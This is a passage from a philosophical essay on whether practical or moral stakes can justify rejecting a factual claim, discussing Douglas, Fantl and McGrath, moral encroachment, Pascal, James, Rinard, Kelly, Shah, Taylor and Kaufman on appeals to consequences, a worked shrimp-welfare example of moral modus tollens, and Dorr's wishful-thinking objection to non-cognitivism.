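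That is Jeffrey's advice on a smaller scale, and scientists can often follow it, but not always. Douglas gives the example of researchers who use death certificates to find out what people died of. The certificates are sometimes wrong, especially about rare cancers such as soft-tissue sarcoma, and nobody knows how often. A researcher who uses them has to judge how far to trust them, and can at least state that judgment openly. Rudner asked for this too. He thought scientists who made such judgments without noticing were leaving part of their method uncontrolled.

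### The same cost in two different roles

In *Values in Science*, Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in a scientist's choices. A value has an *indirect* role when it helps decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given how bad the possible mistakes would be. It has a *direct* role when it is itself a reason for the choice. Douglas uses this distinction to answer the worry that, if values can affect how a scientist reads a slide, nothing prevents her from seeing what she wants to see.

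Values can often properly play a direct role in science, as when a scientist studies a subject because it interests her or rejects a method because it would make monkeys suffer terribly. But Douglas allows ethical and social values only an indirect role in judging what the evidence shows, because giving them a direct role there would be wishful thinking. The inverted inference gives a value that direct role.

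The same consideration can play either an indirect or a direct role in a medical judgment. As Douglas notes, emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks in order to miss very few real ones. Suppose a man arrives with chest pain when the ward is nearly full. Admitting him may mean turning away someone who needs the bed more, so the doctor may reasonably want somewhat stronger signs than usual. The bed shortage then plays an indirect role, because it affects how much evidence she requires. If she instead concludes that he is probably not having a heart attack because beds are short, she gives the shortage a direct role, although it is not evidence about his heart.

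Kevin Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, argues that Douglas draws the line between direct and indirect roles in several ways that don't match. Sometimes she contrasts the direct consequences of a choice with the consequences of error. But if scientists wrongly declare a pesticide safe and more people get cancer, the cancers are both a consequence of error and a fairly direct consequence of the announcement. Sometimes she contrasts intended consequences with the consequences of error, which leaves out the unexpected effects of accepting something true. Douglas replies that the distinction is mainly about a value's logical role, which is either to help judge whether the evidence is enough or to be offered as a reason for the claim. Elliott's examples don't undermine the distinction on that reading. A fear of causing cancer can make a scientist demand more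 evidence that the pesticide is safe, but it is not evidence about what the pesticide does.

Elliott also separates accepting a claim as a basis for action from believing that it is true. He takes Douglas to be writing about the first, since she treats a scientist's public statements as actions. The word "accept" covers both, so they are easy to confuse. A buckle inspector who says that he "rejects" the suggestion of a defect may mean only that he is going to sell the buckles. If his manager hears this as "the buckles are fine", the manager doesn't learn that the inspector still has a credence of 0.2 that there is a defect.

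People cannot see which role a value plays in someone else's reasoning, and may not know which role it plays in their own. Douglas suggests watching how a person responds to new evidence. If he doesn't accept a claim at a credence of 0.9 because his threshold is 0.99, evidence that raises his credence to 0.995 should change his mind. If no evidence changes his mind, either he cares enormously about avoiding one kind of mistake or his values have taken the place of evidence. He can defeat this test by raising his threshold whenever the evidence approaches it, so it helps to ask him in advance how much evidence would be enough.

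### Whether high stakes can take away knowledge

Rudner wrote about accepting hypotheses, which he treated as something a scientist can decide to do. The book chapter *Pragmatic Encroachment* observes that several philosophers have since made similar claims about a wider range of notions, including knowledge. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that whether someone knows something can depend on their practical situation as well as their evidence.

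Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend this view in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*. They argue that you know a claim only if it is rational for you to act as if it were true, which means doing whatever would be rational if it were true. In one of their examples, a driver on the night before Thanksgiving tells his spouse that there is no need to stop for yams because "I know we have them at home." Suppose he does know this, and also knows that driving straight home is best if there are yams there. Then he knows that driving straight home is best, and it would be very odd to say that doing so was still irrational.

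The same evidence can make an action rational for one person and not for another when their stakes differ. Suppose a woman remembers parking legally on a quiet country street where the police have never given anyone a ticket. She has no reason to go out and check. Then she hears that the police are about to start giving tickets there. Her memory is as good as before, but it may now be irrational for her not to check. On Fantl and McGrath's principle, she no longer knows that the car is legally parked, even though it is and she knew it an hour ago. If the principle is right, the main alternative to this conclusion is that knowledge always requires the best possible justification, in which case people know very little.

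Many people find this hard to believe because it implies that her husband, who remembers the parking just as well but doesn't care about tickets, may know that the car was parked legally when she does not, and that she may know it again once the police leave. McGrath (2016), in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, examines a way to avoid this implication. Knowledge gives a person a reason to act, but other considerations can defeat that reason, so the woman could know that she parked legally and still have good reason to check. The two sides disagree about the word "know", but neither needs to say that the police have made it less likely that she parked legally.

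### Whether moral stakes can take away justification

In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Rima Basu (2021) describes a similar view, *moral encroachment*, on which moral considerations can bear on whether a belief is justified. She distinguishes it from *doxastic wronging*, the idea that a person can wrong someone merely by believing something about them, but accepts both.

The usual examples involve prejudice. At a club in Washington, a woman mistook the historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, for a member of staff. Suppose she had noticed that nearly every black man in the building worked there. The statistics alone would then seem to support her belief well, but many people feel that something was wrong with it besides its being false.

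Defenders of moral encroachment explain this in two ways. On what Jaakko Hirvelä calls the moderate view, the moral status of the actions a belief would license affects how much evidence the belief needs. If the woman acts on her belief and is wrong, she insults a man by ordering him to fetch her coat, so she needs more than a statistic. Hirvelä lists Sarah Moss and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger among those who hold this view. On the radical view, which Basu defends, the moral status of the belief itself affects how much evidence it needs, whether or not the woman ever acts on it.

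The radical view has trouble with credences. According to *Belief, Credence, and Moral Encroachment* (2021), nearly all its defenders say that morality affects what people may rationally believe but not how confident they may rationally be, yet their best-known reasons apply to both. Franklin might be just as offended to learn that the woman had not quite believed he was a waiter, but had given it a probability of 95 per cent. If morality should lower that figure, then moral considerations will change her estimate without any new evidence, and she will misjudge how many of the people she meets are staff. If morality should not affect the figure, it is unclear why the belief wrongs him and the 95 per cent does not.

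Moderate encroachment avoids this problem, since it can leave credences as they are and raise the threshold for acting on them. Jorgensen Bolinger (2020) points out in *Varieties of moral encroachment* that the different versions do not all face the same objections. But *Morality Does Not Encroach* questions a motive behind many of them, the hope that what we morally ought to believe will always match what the evidence supports, and argues that a complete match is implausible. The woman may have had a belief that fitted her statistics but that a decent person would not have acted on.

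### From "you may not act on it" to "it is false"

If Fantl and McGrath are right, a person can validly reason, "If I knew this claim, it would be rational for me to act as if it were true. It isn't rational for me to act that way, so I don't know it." This is the strongest argument that encroachment supports for not accepting a claim because of the action it would justify.

This view does not justify concluding that the claim is false. People can fail to know a true claim because they don't believe it, because their evidence is thin or, on this view, because too much is at stake. Fantl and McGrath compare two people with equally good evidence for the same true claim, of whom only the one with less at stake knows it. The comparison requires the claim to stay true when the stakes rise. The moral version has the same limit. At most, it shows that a person isn't justified in believing something,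 and a person who isn't justified in believing that a man is a waiter may have no better grounds for believing that he isn't.

Often the argument does not even show that a person doesn't know the claim. To act as if a claim were true is to do what would be best if it were true, and that depends on the person's aims. In another of Fantl and McGrath's examples, an aide tells the presidential candidate Dennis Kucinich that he knows he is going to lose and should drop out. A second aide answers that Kucinich is staying in to spread his message. Given that aim, staying in the race is a way of acting as if he will lose, so his refusal to drop out is no sign that he doesn't know he will.

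The same goes for someone in 1980 who thought it would be wrong to pardon the Birmingham Six even if the police had lied. His opposition to the pardon gave him no reason to doubt that he knew they had lied, because he would have opposed it either way. Encroachment matters only for actions that would be right if the claim were true and harmful if it were false. People who make the inverted inference often object to an action whether or not the claim is true, so the stakes of being wrong don't affect how much evidence they need.

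### The bar for denying a claim

Denying a claim is a decision, just as accepting it is, and a mistaken denial can also have serious consequences. Yet people who demand very strong evidence for a claim sometimes act as if denying it requires none.

Suppose a health agency can say that a chemical is harmful, that it is harmless, or that the agency does not know yet. Wrongly calling the chemical harmful leads to a loss of 20, and wrongly calling it harmless leads to a loss of 99. Saying "we don't know yet" leads to a loss of 1, because someone has to pay for more research. Let *p* be the agency's credence that the chemical is harmful.

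- Calling it harmful has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 20, which is less than 1 when *p* is above 0.95.
- Calling it harmless has an expected cost of *p* × 99, which is less than 1 when *p* is below about 0.01.

Anywhere in between, including at 0.2, the agency should say that it does not know.

Now suppose the manufacturer persuades the agency that the loss from wrongly calling the chemical harmful would be 100 instead of 20. The credence needed to say "harmful" rises from 0.95 to 0.99. The credence needed to say "harmless" stays the same, because the loss from wrongly saying "harmless" has not changed. An agency with a credence of 0.97 that the chemical is harmful should withdraw its warning and say that it does not know, but it has no new reason to say that the chemical is safe.

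A fixed penalty of 1 for saying "we don't know yet" is too low. If people keep using the chemical while the research goes on, that answer has some of the same effects as calling it harmless, so the penalty should rise with the probability that the chemical is harmful. An agency that must decide today whether to restrict the chemical has to compare the two mistakes directly, as the drug inspector did.

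Researchers face the same trade-off when they choose a standard of statistical significance, which sets how large a difference between the dosed and undosed animals must be before they count it as an effect. Douglas explains that a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Using more animals can reduce both errors, but even a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million. When a small study's result doesn't meet a strict standard, the chemical may be harmless, or the study may have been too small to detect the harm.

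In the debate over moral encroachment, *Moral Encroachment and Moral Reasons For and Against Withheld Belief* likewise argues that if moral considerations can be reasons for withholding a belief, they can also be reasons against withholding it, since a person who withholds may miss an important truth. *A Case against Radical Moral Encroachment* (2024) considers a listener who wrongs a witness by withholding belief in what she says. Because of that wrong, the listener needs stronger reasons to withhold belief, though the listener's reasons for doubt may still be strong enough.

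Denning gave great weight to one side of this comparison when he spoke of an "appalling vista". A judge who feared wrongly finding that the police had lied could reasonably have asked for strong evidence first. But he would also have had to weigh the harm of wrongly disbelieving the men, who stayed in prison for another eleven years.

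## The view that practical reasons can justify believing or staying silent

According to encroachment, the stakes can change how much evidence a belief needs. Some philosophers go further and hold that the benefits of a belief can themselves be reasons to hold it. Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, calls this view reasons pragmatism. If they are right, a person might sometimes be justified in refusing to believe an unwelcome claim without any argument that it is false.

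### Pascal's wager

The most famous argument of this kind comes from Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician. Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Pascal instead tried to show that we ought to believe in God, while admitting that "we do not know if He is".

In modern terms, let *p* be a person's credence that God exists, which can be any number above zero. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness. If not, they have given up some finite pleasures, worth C. The expected value of believing is then

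*p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × C = ∞,

while an unbeliever can expect a finite amount at best. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* compares this to buying a lottery ticket, which can be rational even when the chance of winning is low if the prize is valuable enough.

The calculation does not change *p*. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.01 and accepts every step still has a credence of 0.01 at the end, but now has a reason to wish it were higher.

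Pascal's wager has problems even as advice. There might be a god who punishes people for believing in order to get a reward. An infinite prize also makes too many options equally good, since tossing a coin to decide whether to become a believer has infinite expected value. Even a version without these problems would only be an argument for acquiring a belief.

Pascal knew that accepting the argument would not produce the belief. He imagines a listener who protests, "I am so made that I cannot believe." He advises this man to copy people who have already come to believe, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief comes naturally.

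Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, considers how Pascal's wager might lead a man called Bob to believe in God. A religious community that rewards pious behaviour might condition him into believing. Living among believers might change how he weighs the evidence, so that arguments he once thought weak come to seem strong. Or God might reveal himself only to people who approach him in the right spirit, in which case Bob's experience of God would be his reason for believing. Bob could also take a pill that causes belief, if one existed. In each case, he reasons from the wager only to an action, such as going to mass or taking the pill, and not from "believing would benefit me" to "God exists".

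### James's four conditions

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James defended believing without sufficient evidence, but only under certain conditions. One is that the choice between two hypotheses must be what he calls a genuine option, meaning that it is living, forced and momentous.

An option is living if the person is at least somewhat willing to act on each hypothesis. James thought that a choice between theosophy and Islam would probably be dead for his audience, because neither appealed to them. An option is forced if the person can't avoid choosing. According to Princeton course notes on *The Will to Believe*, a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always forced, because declining to choose amounts to not doing it. An option is momentous if a lot depends on it, especially if the opportunity will soon pass. The notes' example is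 a caller who offers a free year-long tour of Europe and Asia to someone who must accept immediately.

The last condition is that intellectual means cannot settle the question. When all four hold, James thinks a person may let hopes and feelings decide. He also thinks that waiting for proof risks missing a truth. He compares someone who demands proof of God with a man who trusts nobody's word without proof, and so misses the friendship that a more trusting person would enjoy.

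Most claims about risk fail James's last condition, that evidence cannot settle the question. A surveyor can find out whether a hull is rotten, a laboratory can test a batch of vaccine for live virus, and astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. James's argument does not justify settling these questions by hope, however momentous they are.

The case is less clear when the evidence will not arrive in time. Suppose a mayor has to decide today whether to evacuate a town near a volcano, and geologists cannot tell him whether it will erupt this month. His decision is forced and momentous. The tremors and the record of past eruptions don't settle the question, but they might support a credence of 0.1. Like the drug inspector, he can act on that credence, by sending the buses, without believing that the volcano will erupt.

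James might reply that this separates belief from action too sharply, because he thinks any willingness to act involves some tendency to believe. If so, a mayor who sends the buses already believes to some degree that the volcano will erupt. But a credence of 0.1 is a degree of belief, and the mayor doesn't need to raise it to send the buses.

### Whether belief answers to the same reasons as action

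Rinard's *No Exception for Belief* (2017) drops James's restrictions. She imagines someone who receives a machine with three buttons and a book of research on happiness. The book links happiness to spending time in nature, listening to music and believing in an afterlife. One button transports the person to a rainforest in Costa Rica, another plays a favourite CD, and the third instantly produces belief in an afterlife, although the person's evidence is strongly against one. Most people would say that pressing the first two buttons could lead to a perfectly rational holiday. Rinard argues that the belief produced by the third could be rational too.

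Her principle, Equal Treatment, is that whatever makes it rational to wear a raincoat or listen to a CD also determines whether it is rational to hold a belief. She does not say what that is, but if actions are rational when they have the highest expected value, then a belief is rational when holding it has the highest expected value, whatever the evidence.

On Rinard's view, people should still usually follow the evidence, because true beliefs are usually more useful. For example, someone who wants to hear a talk needs to know when it starts. Rinard compares always following the evidence to always singing in tune, which is normally a good policy for a singer, but not when a tyrant threatens to torture him unless he sings out of tune.

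Rinard also thinks that her principle fits some cases better than the view that only evidence counts. A patient with a dangerous illness may be more likely to survive if she expects to recover. A couple may promise to stay together while knowing that about half of such marriages end in divorce. In a third case, someone believes that racial groups do not differ in ability, although the evidence is too thin to support any view on the question. Rinard's principle allows that this belief could be rational. People who follow Davis's advice to base racial justice on moral conviction do not need the belief.

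Rinard denies that her view licenses wishful thinking. A wishful thinker believes something because it would be good if it were true, whereas she asks whether it would be good to believe it. She might wish that she would sprout wings if she jumped off her roof, but believing it would be a disaster. For the same reason, her principle doesn't justify the belief of Clifford's shipowner that his ship was sound, provided that the passengers' lives count. The belief made him happy, but it also led him to send them to sea.

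Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, had already argued against views like Rinard's. He holds that practical considerations cannot make a belief rational, because beliefs are not based on them. He identifies what a belief is based on by asking what would make the person give it up.

Suppose an agnostic accepts Pascal's wager, immerses herself in religious life and comes to believe in God. Then a despot seizes power and begins persecuting believers. Believing is no longer to her advantage, but she will typically go on believing, though she may look for a way to lose her faith. If the despot had seized power before her conversion was complete, she would have given up trying to believe. Kelly concludes that the expected benefits were the basis for her effort to believe, but not for the belief itself. He claims only to have shifted the burden of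 argument to the other side, not to have proved his case, and he says he has no confident answer to why beliefs cannot rest on practical considerations.

Rinard replies that some beliefs do seem to rest on practical reasons. Some theists say they believe because faith gives their lives meaning. The philosopher Roger White reports that as a small child he chose to believe there were no monsters under his bed because it would make his life easier. Neither example is strong evidence, since people often misjudge why they believe things. Kelly's test also seems to count against White's example, because it is hard to imagine that an offer of sweets would have made him believe in the monsters again.

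Shah bases his objection on what people do when they ask themselves what to believe. Someone who wonders whether to believe that it is snowing looks out of the window. Shah says the question whether to believe a claim "inevitably gives way to the factual question" whether it is true. A husband might be happier if he believed his wife was faithful, but he cannot arrive at that belief just by thinking about how happy it would make him.

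Shah explains this by arguing that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, that a belief is correct only if it is true. Imagining has no such standard, so people can imagine snow without first checking the weather. He concludes that only evidence can be a reason for belief, a view called evidentialism. But he separates the question of what to believe from that of what belief to bring about, and says pragmatists "would win hands down" if the debate were about the second question.

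Rinard answers that Shah assumes what he needs to prove. Someone with the three-button machine may know that there is no afterlife and still ask whether she should believe in one. *Does Truth Govern Belief?* (2005), a blog post about an earlier paper of Shah's, similarly defends a distinction between reasons for believing something and reasons for the thing believed. Shah could reply that the woman is really asking whether to press the button, but Rinard could say that pressing it is how she carries out her decision to believe, just as pressing "play" is how she listens to a CD.

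That part of the dispute is largely about what the question "Should I believe this?" means. Rinard's appeal to simplicity raises a more substantial issue. She argues that evidentialists have to make a special exception for belief. Singh denies this in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*, and Kelly's examples help show why one might. If a wild animal is more likely to attack people who are afraid, someone facing it would be better off without fear. But the fear is based on the danger, and the advantage of being calm does not make the animal any less frightening. If fear works this way, belief is not the only exception. Belief seems more like fear than like an action such as wearing a raincoat, so the charge of special treatment is weaker than it first appears.

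Kelly does think that practical considerations can make it rational to *suppose* something. When making plans, people might suppose that an unlikely disaster will happen, because only extensive preparation would save them if it did.

Consequences can also influence beliefs by affecting which questions people investigate. In Kelly's example, a parent who cannot sleep until she believes that her child has arrived safely reasonably makes a phone call to find out. But someone could make a policy of investigating further only when the current evidence is unwelcome. Each of their beliefs might always fit the evidence they had, yet their beliefs as a whole would lean towards what they wanted to believe. A town that commissions a second survey only when the first finds a danger will tend to make the same mistake.

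None of these philosophers claims that the benefits of a belief are evidence for it. In Rinard's example, the evidence against an afterlife is just as strong after the person presses the button. Shah imagines Bob accepting a general principle that whatever is good for him is probably true, perhaps because he thinks a law of nature guarantees it. Bob would then be treating benefits as evidence, but Shah says he would be relying on an unwarranted principle.

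Even if Rinard is right that practical reasons can justify belief, someone who is happier not believing in a danger has at most a reason to avoid the belief. He can't use that reason to answer a neighbour who asks whether the danger is real.

### From believing to saying

Saying something is an action, so its consequences can be reasons for or against saying it. But people can use those reasons to stop an inconvenient discussion. Jessica Taylor explored this problem in a 2019 online dialogue.

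In the dialogue, a charity called People Against Drowning Puppies claims that it spent $1.2 million in a year and saved 2,170 puppies, at a cost of about $553 each. Carter, who has talked to former employees, calculates that the true number is 138, which would make the cost about $8,700 per puppy. Quinn interrupts to say that it is bad to say this, whether or not it is true, because the charity will lose donations and more puppies will drown.

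Jeff Kaufman (2019), in *Appeals to Consequences*, points out that Taylor uses "appeal to consequences" more broadly than usual, to also include arguing that people should not *say* something because saying it would have bad consequences. Quinn argues only about what to say, and leaves open whether Carter's figure is right.

Taylor worries that this kind of objection makes it too easy to silence people. Quinn's argument assumes that the charity does enough good to deserve its donations, which Carter's figure calls into question. When Carter says that the charity seems to have been dishonest, Quinn objects that this is harmful too. Carter therefore cannot challenge the claim of harm without being told that the challenge is harmful. But whether a statement does harm is a question of fact, and they can answer it only if they are free to discuss the evidence.

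Quinn has to rely on what other people say to judge which charities are good, and if many people behave like Quinn, they may have kept quiet about bad news for equally good motives. Taylor proposes considering consequences when setting general rules, such as a rule protecting people's privacy, but not during particular arguments about what is true. She also allows individuals to keep quiet when they think speaking would do harm.

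Kaufman thinks the puppy example makes Taylor's case look easier than it is, because publishing Carter's figure would do good. It would encourage people to care whether charities work, and it might stop an organisation that recommends animal charities from sending donors to a bad one. He proposes a harder case, in which Carter is a researcher whose small study of a new infant vaccine has found a higher rate of autism in the vaccinated group. Many people already believe that vaccines cause autism, a belief Kaufman describes as wrong and harmful.

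Other researchers might confirm the result, in which case doctors would stop using the vaccine, or they might find that it was a fluke or that the study had a flaw. But if newspapers report that scientists have finally admitted that vaccines cause autism, parents may refuse unrelated vaccines and people may die of measles. Kaufman thinks Carter should tell other researchers and the US drug regulator, and look for money to run a larger study, but should not take the story to the mainstream media.

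Some invented figures show why this can be sensible. Suppose that 2 in 100 children are autistic without the vaccine, and that Carter finds 3 in a vaccinated group of 50. A group of that size will contain exactly 3 autistic children about 6 per cent of the time if the vaccine has no effect, and about 23 per cent of the time if it triples the rate. The result is roughly four times as likely in the second case. If Carter's credence that the vaccine triples the rate was 1 in 1,000 before the study, it should now be about 4 in 1,000.

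That could easily justify a larger study before millions of infants receive the vaccine, but not a headline that leaves readers thinking the harm is proven. The figure is the same whether Carter tells a colleague, the regulator or a newspaper, but these audiences differ in how well they are likely to understand it and in what they will do if they misunderstand.

Kaufman therefore recommends talking freely with friends and colleagues, who share enough background to understand a tentative result, and taking more care with large audiences. For most public posts in between, he says it is enough to be "sufficiently verbose, boring, or informal". This fits most of what Taylor wants. Carter's result still reaches people who can check it, whereas Quinn tries to stop the discussion before anyone has checked anything.

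But Kaufman's approach has a drawback that Taylor's worry helps to explain. Parents can take the absence of reports as evidence that a vaccine is safe only if they think researchers would report a danger. Holding back one doubtful result may prevent a scare, but a habit of holding results back would make honest reassurance less believable. This is a good reason to publish the larger study whatever it finds.

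"This is harmful to say" is a practical claim, and people can test it by asking who will hear the statement and what they are likely to do. The answer also depends on how likely the statement is to be true, because keeping quiet about a dangerous vaccine does harm too. People make the inverted inference only when they treat the harm of saying something as a reason to think it is false. Ordinary words like "irresponsible" make this easy, because calling a report irresponsible can mean that people should not repeat it or that the evidence for it is poor, and listeners may take the first as proof of the second. Someone who thinks that warnings about AI encourage violence has a reason to want them worded carefully, but that is not a reason to conclude that AI is safe.

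Quinn could avoid this mistake and still keep quiet about the 138 puppies in public. But when deciding where to send a donation, Quinn should use Carter's figure if the evidence supports it.

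## The view that an unacceptable implication counts against a claim

If someone knows that an action is wrong, or that a supposed duty does not exist, they can infer that at least one of the premises supporting it is false. This argument is called moral modus tollens, after the logical rule that infers "not P" from "if P, then Q" and "not Q". It is the best defence of rejecting a factual claim because of what the claim would justify. Merely disliking the action does not refute the claim, because an unwelcome action may still be right.

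### A mistake somewhere in the argument

People often reject a claim because it implies something false, and this reasoning is valid, since true premises cannot entail a false conclusion. A medical student who reads a clever argument that surgeons should kill a healthy visitor and give his organs to five patients can conclude that the argument contains a mistake before she finds it. She is surer that the killing would be wrong than that only the number of survivors matters, so it is sensible for her to keep the first belief.

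But she would be foolish to conclude that the five patients have nothing wrong with them, because she has their test results and the moral premise is much easier to doubt. It is harder to choose which premise to reject when the factual claim is uncertain, because a moral verdict then seems able to lower a person's confidence in that claim.

### A worked example with shrimp

Imagine a donor who is wondering whether to move most of his charity spending to the welfare of farmed shrimp. Three credences matter:

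- *p*, that farmed shrimp suffer
- *e*, that moving the money would reduce their suffering
- *m*, that suffering counts by its intensity and the number of sufferers alone, whatever the species

Farms hold so many shrimp that, if all three claims are true, he is required to move the money. Assume that the claims are independent of one another, and that nothing else could create the requirement. The probability that he is required to move the money is then *pem*, and the probability that he is not is 1 − *pem*. The probability that shrimp suffer and he is still not required to move it is *p*(1 − *em*), since either *e*'s claim or *m*'s must then be false. If he learns for certain that he is not required to move the money, his credence that shrimp suffer should therefore become

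*p*(1 − *em*) / (1 − *pem*).

The same method gives his new credences in the other two claims. Two sets of invented figures produce very different results.

| Claim | Weak supporting premises | Strong supporting premises |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp suffer (*p*) | 0.40 falls to 0.36 | 0.40 falls to 0.06 |
| The money would help (*e*) | 0.50 falls to 0.47 | 0.95 falls to 0.92 |
| Only intensity and number count (*m*) | 0.30 falls to 0.26 | 0.95 falls to 0.92 |

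In the first case, the donor had good reason to doubt the other two premises, so he learns little about shrimp from finding that one of the three is false. In the second, he was nearly certain of the other two, so this finding counts almost entirely against the claim that shrimp suffer. The verdict multiplies the odds that shrimp suffer by 1 − *em*, which is 0.85 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second.

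So the inference from "I am not required to do that" to "the claim is probably false" can be strong, but a person who makes it needs high credence in both the means premise and the moral premise.

The assumption that nothing else could create the requirement is fairly harmless. For example, the donor might also have a duty to help because shrimp farms destroy mangrove swamps, but if that reason has nothing to do with whether shrimp suffer, it drops out of the calculation of *p*.

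It matters more that *e* and *m* are independent of the factual claim, meaning that the donor would still accept both figures if he found out that shrimp suffer. Schroeder (2009), in *How Not to Avoid Wishful Thinking*, gives the example of someone who says that if the moon is green cheese, he is a billy goat. He accepts this only because he is sure the moon isn't cheese. If he discovered that it was, he should drop the conditional rather than conclude that he is a billy goat. Similarly, the donor may have agreed readily that species makes no difference because he was thinking of dogs and cows. If his credence in the moral premise would drop to 0.3 on finding that shrimp suffer too, then even with *e* at 0.95 the verdict lowers *p* only from 0.4 to 0.32.

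### Where the verdict comes from

The calculation assumes that the donor has learned that he is not required to move the money. But with the strong premises, his own figures imply a 36 per cent chance that he is required to. If he is now certain that he isn't, his certainty must come from something other than those figures.

He may have thought, "Of course I don't owe most of my giving to shrimp. They can't feel anything." If so, he reached his verdict by assuming that shrimp do not suffer. Using the verdict to support that assumption is circular, so it doesn't justify the fall from 0.4 to 0.06.

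One way to find out is to ask him to suppose that shrimp suffer as much as a dog would, and that the money would help them. If he says he would then have to move the money, his verdict probably rested on the assumption that shrimp feel nothing. If he says he still wouldn't have to, he reached the verdict without that assumption. But he has also rejected the moral premise, since he thinks that being able to prevent a great deal of suffering would not create the duty. He should lower *m* and can leave *p* at 0.4. In animal welfare research, Bob Fischer makes a similar objection to people who reject estimates of animals' capacities because of what the estimates would require.

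A verdict counts against the claim that shrimp suffer only if its source would probably have given a different one if they did. For example, suppose the donor has a friend who is a marine biologist and also the best judge of moral questions he knows. She spends a year studying whether shrimp suffer and tells him only that he need not move his money. Because her verdict rests on that study, he can reasonably infer that she found little sign of suffering, provided he is confident that the money would help and that species makes no moral difference.

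Her answer would still not justify the full drop, because she might be wrong or just being tactful. Suppose she would say "you needn't" 90 per cent of the time if he needn't and, because she dislikes telling people how to spend their money, 45 per cent of the time if he must. Then, with the strong premises, his credence that shrimp suffer should fall to about 0.27 rather than 0.06.

The donor's sense of what he owes is different from her report. He is about equally likely to find the demand absurd whether or not shrimp suffer, much as the shipowner would have disliked his repair bill even if the hull had been sound. The feeling may be a reason to doubt the moral premise, but it shouldn't change how likely he thinks it is that shrimp suffer.

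He might instead try to establish the verdict by arguing that life would be better if morality asked less of people. Enoch (2009) defends a version of this step in *Wouldn't It Be Nice If p, Therefore, p (for a moral p)*. He agrees that arguments of the form "it would be nice if this were true, so it is true" are usually fallacious, but holds that under certain conditions they are valid when the conclusion is a moral claim. A reply, *Wishful Thinking in Moral Theorizing* (2011), objects that his proposal would allow people to infer that ours is the best of all possible worlds.

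Even if Enoch is right, his proposal covers only moral conclusions. The donor would have concluded "I have no such duty" without learning anything about shrimp, and he would still have to infer from it that "shrimp feel nothing". If he is entitled to the moral conclusion at all, it should make him doubt that the moral importance of suffering depends only on its intensity and how many suffer.

### Edgar and the souls of liars

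A defender of moral modus tollens can answer that people do sometimes learn facts through moral beliefs. The philosopher Cian Dorr assumed this in a 2002 paper and used it to argue against a theory of what moral judgments are.

The theory is non-cognitivism. In the modern form that Dorr attacked, to think that lying is wrong is to have an attitude towards lying, something like a desire that people not lie, rather than to believe a fact about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes several of the theory's attractions. For example, the theory explains why people who judge an act wrong tend to feel some motivation not to do it, without adding special moral properties to the natural world.

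Dorr (2002), in *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking*, argues that such theories cannot explain why some ordinary reasoning is rational. His example is a man called Edgar, who considers this argument:

1. If lying is wrong, the souls of liars will face punishment in the afterlife.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So the souls of liars will face punishment in the afterlife.

At first Edgar accepts only the first premise, that if lying is wrong, liars will suffer for it. Patterson (2023), in *Avoid Avoiding the Wishful Thinking Problem*, supposes that Edgar learned this from reliable testimony. Edgar thinks there is nothing wrong with lying and has no other reason to expect liars to suffer for it. Then he reads some moral philosophy, decides that lying is wrong, and concludes that liars will suffer. Most people would say he has reasoned well.

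For a non-cognitivist, however, only Edgar's attitude changed when he accepted the second premise. He has altered his view of the world to fit his feelings, without learning anything new about the afterlife. Dorr calls this wishful thinking. *The Wishful Thinking Problem for Non-cognitivism* (Guan 2014) repeats a plainer example from the philosopher Robert Mabrito. Jennifer has no idea whether she will get a promotion. Then her circumstances change so that she badly needs the extra money, and she comes to believe that she will be promoted. If Edgar's new moral view is only a kind of desire, it is hard to see why his reasoning is any better than hers.

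Schroeder presents this as a dilemma for non-cognitivists. They must say either that Edgar's inference is irrational, although it looks perfectly sound, or that it is rational to base beliefs about the world on desires. People who think moral judgments are beliefs avoid the dilemma, because they can say that Edgar learned something about lying and combined it with what he already knew. According to Schroeder, mixed theories avoid it too, because on those theories a moral judgment is partly an ordinary belief.

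Like Edgar's argument, the shrimp argument has a moral premise ("I am not required to move the money"), a premise that links a moral claim to a factual one, and a purely factual conclusion. A non-cognitivist donor who uses it seems to draw a conclusion about animals from his own attitude to giving.

#### Three replies to Dorr

David Enoch replied in 2003 that Edgar does gain some evidence, because he can now notice that he disapproves of lying. Suppose Edgar accepts the first premise because every wrong act he knows of has led to punishment. He disapproved of all those acts, so he has just as many examples of punishment following acts he disapproves of. He can therefore predict punishment from his disapproval, which is an ordinary psychological fact.

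Schroeder finds this reply very unpromising. The same reasoning would allow anyone to conclude that acts are wrong exactly when that person disapproves of them. People can also misjudge their own attitudes, as when a trusted therapist persuades a man that he disapproves of something he doesn't mind. Finally, a pattern that holds for wrong acts need not hold for acts that Edgar thinks are wrong, just as watching eagles fly is a bad way to learn that birds in general do.

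James Lenman replies in *Noncognitivism and wishfulness* (2003) that when such an inference is rational, the person always has factual evidence that would support the conclusion without the moral steps. In his example, a man called Derek never breaks the Ten Commandments. Someone who thinks that breaking them is the only way to do wrong can infer that if looking at women lustfully is wrong, Derek never does it. They then notice that the Commandments forbid it, infer that it is wrong, and conclude that Derek never does it. But they could have reached the same conclusion without any moral judgment, because Derek keeps the Commandments and the Commandments forbid lustful looks. Lenman says that if Edgar has no such evidence, he is irrational "by anybody's standards", whatever moral judgments turn out to be.

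Schroeder answers that this works only if people derive their moral views from a general theory, such as "all and only breaches of the Commandments are wrong", which hardly anyone does. Someone can be sure that some fact about an act makes it wrong without knowing which fact. Patterson adds that having a second argument available doesn't help if Edgar isn't using it, because his belief would still rest partly on an attitude.

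According to Guan, Mark Budolfson replies that Dorr relies on an unclear idea of evidence. If evidence means observations, Edgar gets none by reading philosophy, so every theory of moral judgment has the same difficulty. If it includes any new information that can change a person's other beliefs, a non-cognitivist may be able to say that accepting "lying is wrong" gives Edgar evidence.
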